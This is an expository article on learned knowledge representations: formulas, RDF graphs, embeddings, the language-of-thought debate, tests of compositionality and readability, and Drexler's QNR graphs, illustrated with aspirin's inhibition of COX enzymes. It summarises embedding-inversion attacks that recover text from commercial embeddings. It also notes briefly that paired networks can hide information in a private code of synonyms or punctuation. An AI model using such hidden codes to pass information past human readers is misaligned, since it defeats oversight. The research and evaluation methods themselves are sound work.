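# Learned knowledge representations that are language-like, expressive and readable

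## Words, formulas and vectors as ways to hold knowledge

Knowledge representation is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how to store facts in a form a machine can use. Two approaches have divided the field for most of its history. In the symbolic approach, people write facts as formulas or database entries, using discrete symbols with agreed meanings. In the neural approach, a network learns from examples and stores what it learns in vectors, long lists of numbers that no one wrote or can read by looking at them. Ordinary written language, which is older than both, still holds most of what people know.

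Words and formulas are readable and have parts that people can rearrange, but they leave out detail. Vectors can hold very fine detail, but people need special tools to recover even part of what they encode. Some researchers have therefore looked for a representation that a network could learn the way it learns vectors, but that people could read and correct. It would have parts and a grammar, like a language, and express more than words can.

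### One fact in three forms

The sentence "aspirin inhibits COX-1 more strongly than COX-2", for example, compares a drug's effect on two enzymes. COX-1 is active in most tissues and helps blood to clot, while COX-2 appears mainly after injury or infection and drives inflammation. Pharmacologists measure inhibition by the IC50, the concentration of a drug that halves an enzyme's activity, so a lower IC50 means a more potent drug. *Beyond COX-1* (Ornelas, Zacharias-Millward and colleagues, 2017) reports an IC50 for aspirin of about 3.5 micromolar for COX-1 and about 30 micromolar for COX-2, which is between eight and nine times as high.

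The English sentence keeps the direction of that difference and loses its size. It also leaves out the dose, which matters a good deal here. At the blood levels that a low daily dose produces, Ornelas and colleagues expect aspirin to have bonded to more than 70% of the COX-1 in platelets (the cell fragments that start a clot) but to no more than 5% of the COX-2. Nor does the sentence convey that the bond is permanent, and that a platelet stays disabled for its whole ten-day life. Even "strongly" is unclear. It could mean that less aspirin is enough, or that the enzyme loses more of its activity once aspirin has bonded to it. (Both happen to be true.)

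More sentences could supply all of this, but the vagueness has some advantages. The sentence would still be true if a laboratory measured 5 and 25 micromolar, and anyone can correct it by crossing out a word. But verbal categories can omit the comparison altogether. *The role of non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs as adjuncts to periodontal treatment* classifies aspirin among drugs that can completely inhibit both enzymes, and a reader who had only that label would have no reason to suspect a difference.

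A logical formula for the same fact might be:

IC50(aspirin, COX-1) < IC50(aspirin, COX-2)

Given this formula and the statement that IC50(aspirin, COX-2) is below 100 micromolar, a program can mechanically derive that IC50(aspirin, COX-1) is also below 100 micromolar, without any information about what a drug is. But whoever writes the formula has to decide what "strongly" means. Here it means potency, and the other reading would need a separate formula.

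Large collections of facts usually take a simpler form, the triple of subject, relation and object. The web standards body W3C describes the most widely used version in *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026). A set of triples forms a graph, with things as nodes and relations as arrows between them, and the graph amounts to the claim that every asserted triple in it is true. It is easy to edit by adding or removing triples. The aspirin fact, however, does not fit this form well. The obvious triples, (aspirin, inhibits, COX-1) and (aspirin, inhibits, COX-2), leave out the comparison that the fact was meant to express.

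W3C's *Defining N-ary Relations on the Semantic Web* (2004) already addressed how to record the strength of a relation, or someone's certainty about it, when a relation can link only two things. The usual solution is to add a node that represents the inhibition itself and link it to the drug, the enzyme and the 3.5 micromolar value. The 2026 standard adds a tidier method by letting one triple be the object of another, so a graph can record that Bob claims Alice's family name is Liddell without asserting that it is. Either method can store the two numbers, but a person still can't see "more strongly than" at a glance, and a program still needs a separate rule to compare them. The standard also leaves open what most names refer to, and the label "inhibits" is readable because people agree on how to use it.

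The third form is an embedding, a vector that a network learns to use for a word, a sentence, an image or a thing. An embedding of the aspirin sentence would typically contain hundreds or thousands of decimals. Embeddings make search easy. Two vectors are similar when they point in nearly the same direction, which a computer can check by scaling them to the same length, multiplying them number by number and adding up the products. The question "why does a small daily aspirin thin the blood but do little for pain?" shares almost no words with the sentence, yet a good embedding places the two close together. Vectors can in principle also express degree, because they can shift by any amount, so "slightly more strongly" and "far more strongly" can sit at different distances along some direction.

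Nobody can tell by inspecting a particular embedding whether it holds the ratio of eight or nine, and nobody could correct the ratio by hand, since no one would know which of a thousand decimals to change. Closeness between vectors is also a poor guide to truth. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple illustration. If the vector for "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3] and the vector for "jump" is [0.6, 1.8], adding them encodes "dogs jump" as [2.6, 1.5]. But addition ignores order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" get the same vector. So would the aspirin sentence and the false version with COX-1 and COX-2 swapped. Real language models have to encode a fact and its reversal differently, so they do something more elaborate than adding word vectors.

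### How a network comes by its vectors

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how much of a signal passes along it. Each unit adds up the signals it receives and outputs a function of the total. The units' values for a particular input also form a vector, called an activation. In a language model, the embedding of "aspirin" is the same every time the word occurs, but the activations that the network computes from it depend on the words around it.

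Nobody chooses these numbers. Training starts from random ones and improves them by gradient descent, and a toy case shows how. Suppose a network stores aspirin as a = (1.0, 0.2) and COX-1 as c = (0.5, 0.5), and scores the claim "aspirin inhibits COX-1" by multiplying the vectors number by number and adding: 1.0 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. The claim is true, so the score should be 1. The error, or loss, is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. Calculus gives the slope of the loss with respect to each number in a, here −0.4 for both, which means that raising either number slightly would lower the loss. Gradient descent moves each number a small step against its slope:

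new value = old value − step size × slope

With a step size of 0.1, a becomes (1.04, 0.24), the score rises to 0.64 and the loss falls to about 0.13. Training a large network repeats this for billions of numbers over a huge set of examples, using the backpropagation algorithm to compute all the slopes efficiently. As a by-product, things with similar roles end up with similar vectors. Ibuprofen takes part in many of the same facts as aspirin, so its vector gets similar updates and ends up close to aspirin's.

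Gradient descent needs a slope, which makes discrete words awkward for it. For example, one part of a network might have to pass a single word to another part. It scores "blocks" at 2.1 and "slows" at 2.0, and passes on "blocks" because its score is higher. If a small change to a weight raises the score of "slows" to 2.01, nothing changes downstream. The slope is zero, so the gradient doesn't indicate that "slows" would have been better. If the score rises past 2.1, the message switches abruptly to "slows", because there is no intermediate message between the two words.

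Language models can learn from words by gradient descent because the training text supplies the correct next word and the model outputs a probability for every word in its vocabulary, which can rise smoothly. Training is harder when no text supplies the answer, as when a system has to develop its own notation. Engineers can then have the system try different symbols and reinforce the choices that work, but this is slow and noisy. They can also pass on a blend of all the candidate words, weighted by their scores, but the result is a vector again.

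### The case for a language of thought

Philosophers and psychologists were arguing over whether vectors could hold structured thoughts long before these engineering problems became pressing. The symbolic side defended Jerry Fodor's 1975 language of thought hypothesis, which holds that thinking consists of operations on mental symbols that combine much as words do in sentences. Its rival was connectionism, the 1980s name for modelling the mind as a neural network. Fodor and Pylyshyn made the classic attack on connectionism in their 1988 paper *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*.

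"Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture" (Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988) compares two machines that infer A from "A and B". The symbolic machine writes expressions on a tape. The expression "A&B" physically contains the expression "A", so a single rule (from P&Q, write P) covers every case, however complicated P and Q are. The connectionist machine has one node for "A&B" and another for "A", and a connection through which the first activates the second. The "A&B" node has no parts, even though its label does, so every further inference of the same kind needs its own connection.

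One reason to think a mind is like the first machine is productivity. People can in principle understand endlessly many sentences, and a finite brain can do that only by building meanings from reusable parts. The connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland had doubted the premise, pointing out that people get lost in sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that people easily follow other sentences that add clause after clause, such as the nursery rhyme about the house that Jack built. But they preferred to rest their case on an argument that doesn't assume endless capacities.

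Any English speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. This property is called systematicity. Someone who had learned English by memorising a huge phrase book might lack it, since any page of a phrase book can be learned without the others. Thought seems to be systematic too. A person who can think that aspirin inhibits COX-1 more strongly than COX-2 can also think the reverse, if only to reject it. The natural explanation is that the two thoughts consist of the same parts in a different arrangement, and that each part means much the same in both. This is compositionality, in which the meaning of the whole follows from the meanings of the parts and how they are arranged. Idioms support this explanation because they lack both properties. Knowing what "kicked" and "bucket" mean does not tell anyone what "kicked the bucket" means, and the parts of an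 idiom do not recombine freely.

The argument is that nothing about a network of unstructured nodes explains why the ability to handle one sentence about John and the girl should come with the ability to handle the other, as it always does in people. One could still train such a network to handle both.

Many connectionists held that a concept such as CUP is a vector of "microfeatures", which might include having a handle. Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that such features may be finer than any English word, but deny that fineness has anything to do with structure. Having a handle is part of what makes something a cup, but it is not part of the thought in the way "Mary" is part of "John loves Mary". A system with very fine atoms could therefore lack a grammar, and one with coarse atoms could have one. By the same reasoning, a system could have both fine atoms and a grammar, although they did not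 pursue that possibility.

Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023), in *The best game in town*, restate the hypothesis for a period in which neural networks have become far more capable. They put little weight on systematicity, partly because maps are arguably compositional too and nobody thinks of a map as a language. They list six properties instead:

- discrete constituents, so that one can delete "strongly" and leave "aspirin" untouched;
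- independence of roles and fillers, so that COX-1 is the same item whether it comes first or second in the comparison;
- predicates that apply to arguments and yield something true or false;
- logical operators such as "not" and "if";
- availability for inference, automatically and without help from spoken language;
- abstract content, such as "bottle" with no particular shape or colour.

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues treat the properties of a language-like format as separate scales, each a matter of degree, and predict that the properties will tend to occur together. Much of their evidence comes from areas where language seems to play little part. In studies of visual memory, for instance, people forget an object's colour while remembering its orientation, or attach one object's colour to another, as one would expect if the mind stores separate items and joins them. In experiments on learning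 invented concepts (a "wudsy" might be the tallest object that is either blue or green), models with a full set of logical operators built in matched people better than models that relied on resemblance to past examples. These findings are about human minds and do not settle what an artificial network must do. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues say they are not claiming that deep networks could never match the same data. *Language-of-thought hypothesis* (2023), a published commentary, argues that the language of thought may be only a useful simplification of processes that never fully meet its requirements.

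### Structure inside vectors

The main connectionist reply was that a vector can have structure that isn't visible in it. *Symbolic functions from neural computation* (Smolensky, 2012) summarises a research programme in which each symbol is a pattern spread over many artificial neurons, and each neuron contributes to many symbols but has no meaning by itself. Smolensky proved that tree structures, the kind linguists draw for sentences, can be mapped into vectors so that simple linear operations build the trees and take them apart. The mapping uses tensor products, which multiply the vector for an item by the vector for its position.

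*Systematicity redux* presents the critics' dilemma that a network is an inadequate theory of the mind if it cannot explain systematicity, and is no alternative to a language of thought if it explains systematicity by implementing one. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues add that tensor products only simulate compositionality, because the original items do not survive intact in the combined vector.

This dispute about human psychology remains open. The second horn of the dilemma is not a problem for someone designing a way to store knowledge, since a language of thought implemented in learned vectors would be a success. There is now evidence that networks move in that direction on their own. McCoy and colleagues examined seven large language models and found that vectors with an explicit arrangement of items and positions closely approximate the models' own. The same work shows why a reader cannot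 see this structure unaided. Stretching and rotating an orderly vector code leaves its geometry just as orderly for a network, which can easily undo the change, but a person sees only meaningless decimals.

The question is whether one learned representation can be compositional, richer than words and readable at the same time. These aims may conflict. People read a representation by putting it into words, which they can't do for the parts of a vector that no word expresses. Compositionality requires a part to mean much the same thing wherever it appears, but activations get much of their richness from changing with context, so "green" may be represented slightly differently in "green apple" and "green pen". Discrete parts would make a representation easier to read and edit, but they are hard to learn by gradient descent. Ordinary training also doesn't favor readability, because a code that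 no person can follow may lower the loss just as well as a readable one.

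## Measuring expressiveness, compositionality and readability

Researchers have separate tests for how much a representation can express, whether it consists of reusable parts, and whether people can read it. Each test can produce a high score for the wrong reason, so interpreting a score requires knowing what the test measures and what it leaves out.

### How much a vector can hold

Expressiveness is the number of distinctions of meaning that a representation can carry. Counting bits is the simplest way to put an upper limit on it. One bit answers one yes-or-no question. Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes log₂(128,000) bits, or about 17. A vector of 4,096 numbers, at 16 bits per number, has 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits. In principle, one vector could encode nearly 3,900 tokens, although models normally use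 one vector per token.

This ceiling depends only on the vector's size, so a vector of random noise has the same one. To measure how much text a model can actually recover from a vector, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues froze the weights of several language models and trained only a single input vector for each text (*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, 2025). They adjusted the vector by gradient descent for up to 5,000 steps, until the model could reproduce the text from it. They counted 99% of tokens correct as a success. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, succeeded on texts of up to 1,568 tokens. For strings of random words, the limit was 792 tokens.

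Ordinary text goes further because the model supplies part of it. After "once upon a", it needs little help to produce "time". Kuratov and colleagues therefore also measured how many bits of uncertainty about the text the vector removed. The average was about 4,870 bits for old books, 4,770 for recent fan fiction and 4,540 for random words. So the vector's contribution is much the same whatever the text, and it comes to about 7% of the ceiling. (It isn't a practical way to save disk space. The vector takes up more room than the text does.)

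### Why capacity is not usable meaning

The 99% figure overstates how accurately the method reproduces text, because the test gives the model the correct preceding tokens at every step. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment but let the model continue from its own output. Average accuracy on 1,568-token texts fell from 99.96% to about 40%, since a mistake in the first token or two throws off everything after it. They then added tokens to the target one at a time and required perfect reproduction at each stage. This gave vectors that stored 1,438 tokens on average without error.

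Capacity therefore remains large under the stricter test. But a vector that makes a model recite a text perfectly can also make it worse at using that text. Tarasov and colleagues put such a vector before multiple-choice questions, while keeping the text it encoded in the prompt in ordinary words. Llama-3.1-8B's score on HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage, fell from 62% to 41%, where guessing would give 25%. On a test that required the model to write out its answers, it produced almost no valid ones. A random vector in the same position did little harm.

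The distribution of these vectors helps explain why they are of so little use. Kuratov and colleagues trained many vectors for the same text from different starting points, and found them scattered almost as widely as vectors for different texts. Points on the line between two vectors for the same text decoded with errors. *CoRoVA* (2025), a study of code completion, reports that a small change to one of these vectors often yields completely different text, and that a network could learn to produce them only by memorizing examples. In an embedding space that expresses degree, a small step should mean a small change in meaning, and here it doesn't. Methods that train a model to compress prompts into vectors it can still use compress text far less. Kuratov and colleagues cite one that shortens prompts up to 26-fold with minor loss.

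Embeddings made for search aren't trained to store exact wording, but *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) showed that it can be recovered from some of them. Many companies had assumed that these embeddings kept only the gist of a text. In the attack, one network guesses a text from its embedding. The attacker embeds the guess, and a second network revises it using the difference between the two embeddings. After 50 rounds, with a search over several candidates at each round, the method recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly. With another embedding model and passages of about 81 tokens, it recovered 8% exactly.

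Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, applied the same method to newer commercial embeddings, with at most five rounds and texts of 60 to 80 characters. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, they recovered 24.5% of general instructions and 47.4% of health-related ones, ignoring capital letters. Health questions often begin with a phrase like "What are the symptoms of", which may make them easier to guess. As with the packing experiments, part of the recovered text may come from the decoder rather than the vector.

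The information about exact wording in these embeddings is also easily lost. Morris and colleagues found that adding a little random noise lowered search performance by only 2% but cut the reconstruction score to 13% of its original value. An embedding can evidently preserve a text's topic despite noise while encoding its exact words only in very small variations in its values.

Finding a distinction somewhere inside a network is a very weak test if nearly every distinction in the input survives there, and a mathematical result suggests that it does. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that transformers, the standard design for language models, almost surely give different texts different activations. They also made billions of comparisons on six models and found no two texts with the same activations. *Verbalizing Subliminal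 Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) points out that the proof treats activations as exact real numbers, whereas computers round them. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that even when only one text fits the activations, recovering it still requires an efficient way to compute it.

Whether information is usable depends on the operation that uses it. Some search engines give each document a single embedding and rank documents by how well their embeddings match the query's. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) proves that for any fixed number of dimensions, some document collections contain combinations of documents that no query can return as the top results. The search would fail for these combinations even if every document could be reconstructed from its embedding.

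A more informative test of expressiveness starts with two meanings that differ in one respect. For example, one might be that aspirin is eight times as potent against one enzyme as against another, and the other that it is nine times as potent. If the system that uses the representation answers questions about both correctly, the representation expresses the difference in a way the system can use. The test covers only the distinctions that someone thought to ask about, but a vector that merely triggers recitation can't pass it.

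### Matching distances in meaning and code

A system could store every fact perfectly and still give each one an unrelated code, so tests of compositionality look for regularities between codes. Topographic similarity, the oldest commonly used measure, checks whether things with similar meanings have similar codes.

Suppose a system has to name a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square. An orderly code calls them aa, ab, ba and bb, so that the first letter gives the color and the second gives the shape. A shuffled code calls the same objects, in the same order, aa, bb, ab and ba. For every pair of objects, we count how many attributes differ and how many letters differ.

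| Pair | Attributes that differ | Letters that differ (orderly code) | Letters that differ (shuffled code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| red circle, red square | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| red circle, blue circle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| red circle, blue square | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| red square, blue circle | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| red square, blue square | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| blue circle, blue square | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Topographic similarity is the correlation between the meaning column and the code column, and it ranges from −1 to 1. The orderly code's column is identical to the meaning column, so it scores 1. For the shuffled code, both columns average 4/3. The products of their deviations from that average, taken pair by pair, add up to −2/3. The squared deviations in each column add up to 4/3, so the shuffled code scores −2/3 divided by 4/3, which is −0.5.

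A high score shows that the code preserves the pattern of similarities among the meanings. It is weak evidence in this small example, because assigning the four names at random would give a perfect score of 1 a third of the time (eight of the 24 possible assignments).

A low score can also mislead. The shuffled code scores −0.5, but its first letter always gives the shape, with a for circles and b for squares. Only the second letter is irregular, since the same letter means "red" after one first letter and "blue" after the other. In *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) found odder failures in codes they built from known rules. Topographic similarity fell as sentences gained more parts, and it was highest for a one-word vocabulary, which can't convey anything.

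### Rebuilding the whole from its parts

Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, proposed a more direct test called tree reconstruction error. It requires knowing in advance how each input divides into parts, for instance that a red circle consists of "red" and "circle". The evaluator chooses a rule for combining vectors, written \*, and a measure of distance, written δ. The best approximation of the network's code then has the form:

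approximation(red circle) = v(red) \* v(circle)

Gradient descent, or some other search, finds the part vectors v that make the approximations as close as possible to the real codes. The score is the average distance that remains over all n inputs:

TRE = (1/n) × Σ δ(real code, approximation)

To apply this to the four objects, let a be 0 and b be 1, combine parts by addition, and measure distance by adding up the differences between corresponding numbers. For the orderly code, set v(red) = (0, 0), v(blue) = (1, 0), v(circle) = (0, 0) and v(square) = (0, 1). Addition then reproduces all four codes exactly, such as (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1) for the blue square, so the error is 0. For the shuffled code, even the best part vectors get only the first number right every time and miss the second by 0.5 on average, for an error of 0.5. Guessing (0.5, 0.5) for every object would give an error of 1.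 Unlike topographic similarity, this measure therefore reflects the fact that half of the shuffled code is regular.

An error near zero shows that the chosen rule and one fixed vector per part are enough to predict the codes. This is informative only if the rule is simple. Andreas points out that if the evaluator allows any rule, the error can always reach zero, because the rule can be a table that lists the right code for every combination. A network that gives every input the same useless code also has an error of zero, and in experiments where networks invented their own codes, low error often went with poor communication.

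Zero error is not always desirable either. "Nest egg" usually has nothing to do with nests or eggs, so a good representation should treat it as an exception. Andreas measured the error for two-word phrases in a set of word embeddings and compared it with people's ratings of how well the words explain the phrase. As expected, phrases with higher ratings tended to have lower errors, though the correlation was modest (−0.34). "Application form" had one of the lowest errors and "nest egg" one of the highest.

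Liu and Neubig (2022), in *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, applied the idea to 823,000 phrases in four language models, including BERT and GPT-2. A weighted sum of the vectors for a phrase's two halves, plus a constant, predicted the phrase's vector fairly well. But the phrases it predicted well were mostly not the ones people considered compositional, so a model can be compositional by this measure and still handle idioms badly.

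### Compositionality as a short description

Both of these measures require someone to specify the parts. Elmoznino and colleagues offer a definition that does not, based on Kolmogorov complexity (K), the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object. A long string that repeats "ab" has low complexity because a short program can produce it, while a random string needs a program about as long as itself.

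Take a large collection of vectors, Z. One way to describe it compactly is to write a "sentence" in some set of symbols for each vector, and then supply rules that turn the sentences, W, back into vectors. The symbols need not belong to any human language. Since the rules will rarely reproduce the vectors exactly, the program also has to include corrections. Compositionality is then the ratio

C(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z|W)

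The top line is the length of the whole program, including the sentences. The bottom line is the length of the rules plus the corrections, which are what remains once the sentences are given.

For example, if the sentences take 900 units, the rules 50 and the corrections 50, the ratio is 1,000 / 100 = 10. If each sentence is instead an arbitrary label, the rules are a dictionary with an entry for every sentence. If the labels then take 10 units, the dictionary 900 and the corrections 90, the ratio is 1,000 / 990, or just over 1. A ratio of 1 means the mapping from sentences to vectors is arbitrary.

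A high ratio requires both expressiveness and structure. Giving every input the same code doesn't raise the ratio, because such a code is too simple for sentences to help describe it. The advantage of rules also grows with the number of possible objects. With two colors and two shapes, a list of the parts is about as long as a list of the objects, but with 100 of each, the parts take 200 entries and the objects take 10,000. *Minimum Description Length and Compositionality* had already argued for defining compositionality by the simplest description, to distinguish real rules from lists of exceptions.

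The definition would penalize a representation meant to express more than words can, even if its grammar is good, because fine shades of meaning that do not fit discrete symbols end up in the corrections. If the sentences take 350 units, the rules 50 and the corrections 600, the ratio falls to about 1.5, however elegant the rules are. Elmoznino and colleagues call the part left to corrections the "ineffability" of a representation, and suggest that a version of the measure for continuous parts may be possible.

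It is also impossible to compute exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for everything. Elmoznino and colleagues estimated the ratio only where they already had the sentences. They compared image captions in English, French, Spanish, German and Japanese and found the languages about equally compositional, but they had to assume that all five were equally expressive.

### Predicting combinations that were left out

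If a representation reuses its parts, parts found from some combinations should predict the codes for other combinations. Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested this on several kinds of embedding in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*. For sentence embeddings, they used 2,458 requests from a collection of dialogues, each request labelled with three or four of 47 concepts. For example, a request for an adventure film at a particular cinema has the labels "location", "theater name" and "genre". The requests had 90 different combinations of labels, and the researchers averaged the embeddings of all requests with the same combination.

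They then left out one combination, used the other 89 to work out a vector for each concept, and added the relevant concept vectors to predict the missing embedding. They scored the prediction by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, and by whether the right embedding was among the five nearest to the prediction. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with the labels shuffled among the sentences.

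| Embedding model | Cosine similarity | With shuffled labels | Right answer in nearest five | With shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.78 | 0.49 | 59% | 4% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 0.78 | 0.49 | 57% | 4% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 0.94 | 0.82 | 52% | 5% |

All three models did much better than chance. The older word2vec embeddings of single words did worse on a comparable test with roots and suffixes ("weight" + "y" + "ly"), with a cosine similarity of 0.44. Embeddings of film viewers, learned from their ratings, did best, with a similarity of 0.97, though that test had only 14 combinations of age group and gender.

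The columns for shuffled labels are needed to interpret cosine similarity, because Llama 2's vectors, like those of many language models, all point in roughly similar directions. Llama 2 scores highest of the three language models on this measure of compositionality, but it scores 0.82 even with shuffled labels. An untrained BERT model scored 0.988 with both correct and shuffled labels.

The same comparison casts doubt on two of Guo and colleagues' conclusions. The first is that compositionality drops at SBERT's last layer, where cosine similarity falls from 0.94 to 0.78. But the score for shuffled labels falls further, from 0.83 to 0.49, so the advantage of the correct labels grows. The second is that compositionality emerges in training. But the untrained BERT had the right answer among the nearest five 44% of the time, compared with 48% after two million training steps. The untrained model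 presumably scores this high because even random weights preserve some information about the words in a sentence, and sentences with the same labels share many words.

Success on this test shows that a concept contributes roughly the same thing wherever it occurs, but not that the embeddings have a grammar. The labels form an unordered list, and adding vectors ignores order anyway. A test of grammar would have to hold out arrangements as well as combinations, for instance by including dogs only as chasers and then asking about dogs being chased.

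### Whether people can read it

None of the tests so far involves a reader. Readability is the degree to which a person can say what a representation means and predict what changing it will do. *Information Structure in Mappings* (Conklin, 2025) argues that an account of a network's representations has to be in terms people already understand, and warns that measurements of internal structure sometimes fail to predict how a model behaves.

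Embedding inversion doesn't meet this definition of reading, because someone who recovers the aspirin sentence from a vector knows what text went in but still can't predict what changing any of the numbers would do.

A human prediction test checks a description against new cases. Suppose one number in a network's activations is high for "aspirin", "insulin", "penicillin" and "heparin". A person might reasonably describe it as a detector for drug names. Someone using that description would predict a high value for "ibuprofen" and a low one for "dolphin". If the number tracks words that end in "-in", both predictions are wrong. The drug-name description seemed plausible because it fitted all four original words, but the "-in" description fits them too.

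How informative such a test is depends on which new cases it includes. If the number is high for only 1% of words, someone who always predicts "low" will be right 99% of the time without any description. A fair test includes enough high and low cases, along with near misses such as "dolphin". It also needs a comparison group that gets either no description or the description of a different number. A good result then shows that the description helps people predict when the number is high, but not that the network uses the number for anything.

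Another approach is reconstruction from a description. One person or network describes a vector in words, and another has to rebuild the vector from those words alone. A common way to score the result is

score = 1 − (squared error of the rebuilt vector) / (squared error of always guessing the average vector)

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the description was no better than having no description. Vague descriptions score poorly because the reconstruction depends on the information in the words.

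False or uninformative descriptions can still score well. If the describer and the rebuilder are networks that trained together, they may develop a private code in which the choice of synonym or punctuation carries the information. Paraphrasing the description should expose this, since it destroys the code but keeps the meaning. A describer could also copy out the text that the network was reading. Anyone with a copy of the network could then run it on that text and recover the activations exactly, so the description would get a perfect score without showing how the network had interpreted the text. A high score is also possible despite small errors. The direction of the aspirin comparison may account for a tiny share of the numbers in a vector, so a description that reversed it might score nearly as well as a correct one.

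### Edits with a stated effect

Editing tests the second half of the definition. Before making an edit, a person states what it should and shouldn't change. If a system stores aspirin's IC50 for COX-1 as 3.5 micromolar and for COX-2 as 30, changing 3.5 to 35 should reverse its answer about which enzyme aspirin inhibits more strongly. The edit should also change conclusions that depend on this comparison, such as its explanation of why a low dose thins the blood, but not its answers about ibuprofen. A related test replaces a model's vectors with a readable approximation and measures substitution accuracy, which is how often the model still answers correctly.

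If the edit has all the stated effects and no others, the description probably captures something the system uses. One expected answer is much weaker evidence, because a strong enough edit can produce the predicted words through a mechanism unrelated to the description. For example, Kuratov and colleagues could make a model output almost any short text by training a vector for it, but those vectors are not readable. The consequences and the unrelated answers therefore matter as much as the answer the edit targeted.

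In Tarasov and colleagues' experiments, a plausible explanation failed such a test. Transformers use attention to pass information from one position in a text to another, and in some layers of Llama-3.1-8B the packed vector drew between 20% and 60% of all attention. This could have explained why the model's answers were spoiled. The researchers checked by blocking attention to the vector, layer by layer. Blocking it in the layers where it drew the most attention made almost no difference. Blocking it in the first several layers brought HellaSwag accuracy back to normal, but progressively destroyed the model's ability to recite the stored text.

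## Drexler's proposal for graphs of learned vectors

K. Eric Drexler proposed arranging learned vectors in an explicit structure, so that a system could combine the fine detail of embeddings with the movable parts of a formula. Drexler, an engineer best known for his 1986 book on nanotechnology, *Engines of Creation*, set out the idea in a 175-page report, *QNRs* (2021), while at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. A quasilinguistic neural representation, or QNR, is a graph that serves the purpose of a sentence or a longer text. Its nodes, and sometimes its links, carry learned embeddings.

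In *Language for Intelligent Machines*, a short summary of the report, Drexler (2021) argued that AI systems need such a medium to become fully literate, able to write things worth keeping as well as to read. The language models of the time produced fluent text full of facts, but their output did not build up into reliable knowledge. He considered English a poor medium for this because its syntax is limited and gradient descent can't make small adjustments to a word. In a 2022 forum post, *QNR prospects are important for AI alignment research*, he made a case for QNRs in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend.

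### The aspirin fact as a QNR

A QNR for "aspirin inhibits COX-1 more strongly than COX-2" could have six nodes: the drug, the two enzymes, the two inhibitions and the comparison between them. Six links would join the nodes.

| From | Link | To |
|---|---|---|
| inhibition A | drug | aspirin |
| inhibition A | target | COX-1 |
| inhibition B | drug | aspirin |
| inhibition B | target | COX-2 |
| comparison | stronger | inhibition A |
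| comparison | weaker | inhibition B |

The graph gives each inhibition its own node, as W3C recommends for recording the strength of a relation. The "stronger" and "weaker" links show which inhibition is stronger, so swapping them produces the false version of the fact. Adding up word vectors would give the true and false versions the same vector.

Each of these names would be a fixed label in an ordinary knowledge graph. A QNR instead has an embedding for each node, and may have them for the links too. If training went well, the embeddings might add the following.

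| Part of the graph | What the word conveys | What the embedding could add |
|---|---|---|
| aspirin | which drug it is | how closely it resembles ibuprofen and other painkillers |
| inhibition A | that aspirin blocks COX-1 | an IC50 near 3.5 micromolar, and a permanent bond |
| inhibition B | that aspirin blocks COX-2 | an IC50 near 30 micromolar, and little effect at a low daily dose |
| comparison | "more strongly" | a factor of eight or nine, with some allowance for measurement error |
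| "target" link | what the drug acts on | the way in which it acts |

A person looking at the stored graph would see only lists of numbers in place of the last column. They could easily correct the direction of the comparison by moving two links, but correcting the factor from nine to eight would be as hard as in a single sentence embedding. An engineer could move the two IC50 values into their own nodes, where anyone could edit them, but each detail moved this way becomes an ordinary database entry again.

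A graph can also spare readers from working out what a word refers to. In "Aspirin inhibits COX-1. It does so permanently," the reader has to infer that "it" means aspirin, but in a graph both statements can link to the same aspirin node. Drexler expects such explicit links, together with rich embeddings, to make QNRs more compositional, because the meaning of each part would depend less on distant parts.

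### Learning the code from text

Drexler intends training, rather than human designers, to determine what the embeddings mean. One of his proposals is to translate text into QNRs and back. An encoder network would read a sentence and output a graph, and a decoder network would then have to reproduce the sentence from the graph alone. The graph would act as a bottleneck, a narrow channel that all the information has to pass through. A standard loss for such a task is

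loss = −Σ log₂ p(correct word | earlier words, graph)

where p is the probability that the decoder gives to each correct word. Suppose the decoder has reached "aspirin inhibits" and must name the enzyme that aspirin inhibits more strongly. If the graph leaves out the direction of the comparison, the decoder can do no better than give each enzyme a probability of 0.5, and the loss for that word is 1 bit. If the graph includes the direction and the decoder gives the right enzyme 0.99, the loss falls to about 0.014 bits. Gradient descent would therefore push the encoder to include the direction.

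Drexler suggests training on several tasks at once, which could include translation. The exact English wording is of little use to a decoder that has to produce French, so training on translation should favor graphs that capture meaning.

A link in a graph is either present or absent, so gradient descent can't adjust it in small steps. Drexler notes that graphs can be made differentiable. A common way to do this is to give every possible link a strength between 0 and 1. Six nodes have 30 possible directed links, and training could gradually strengthen the useful ones and weaken the rest.

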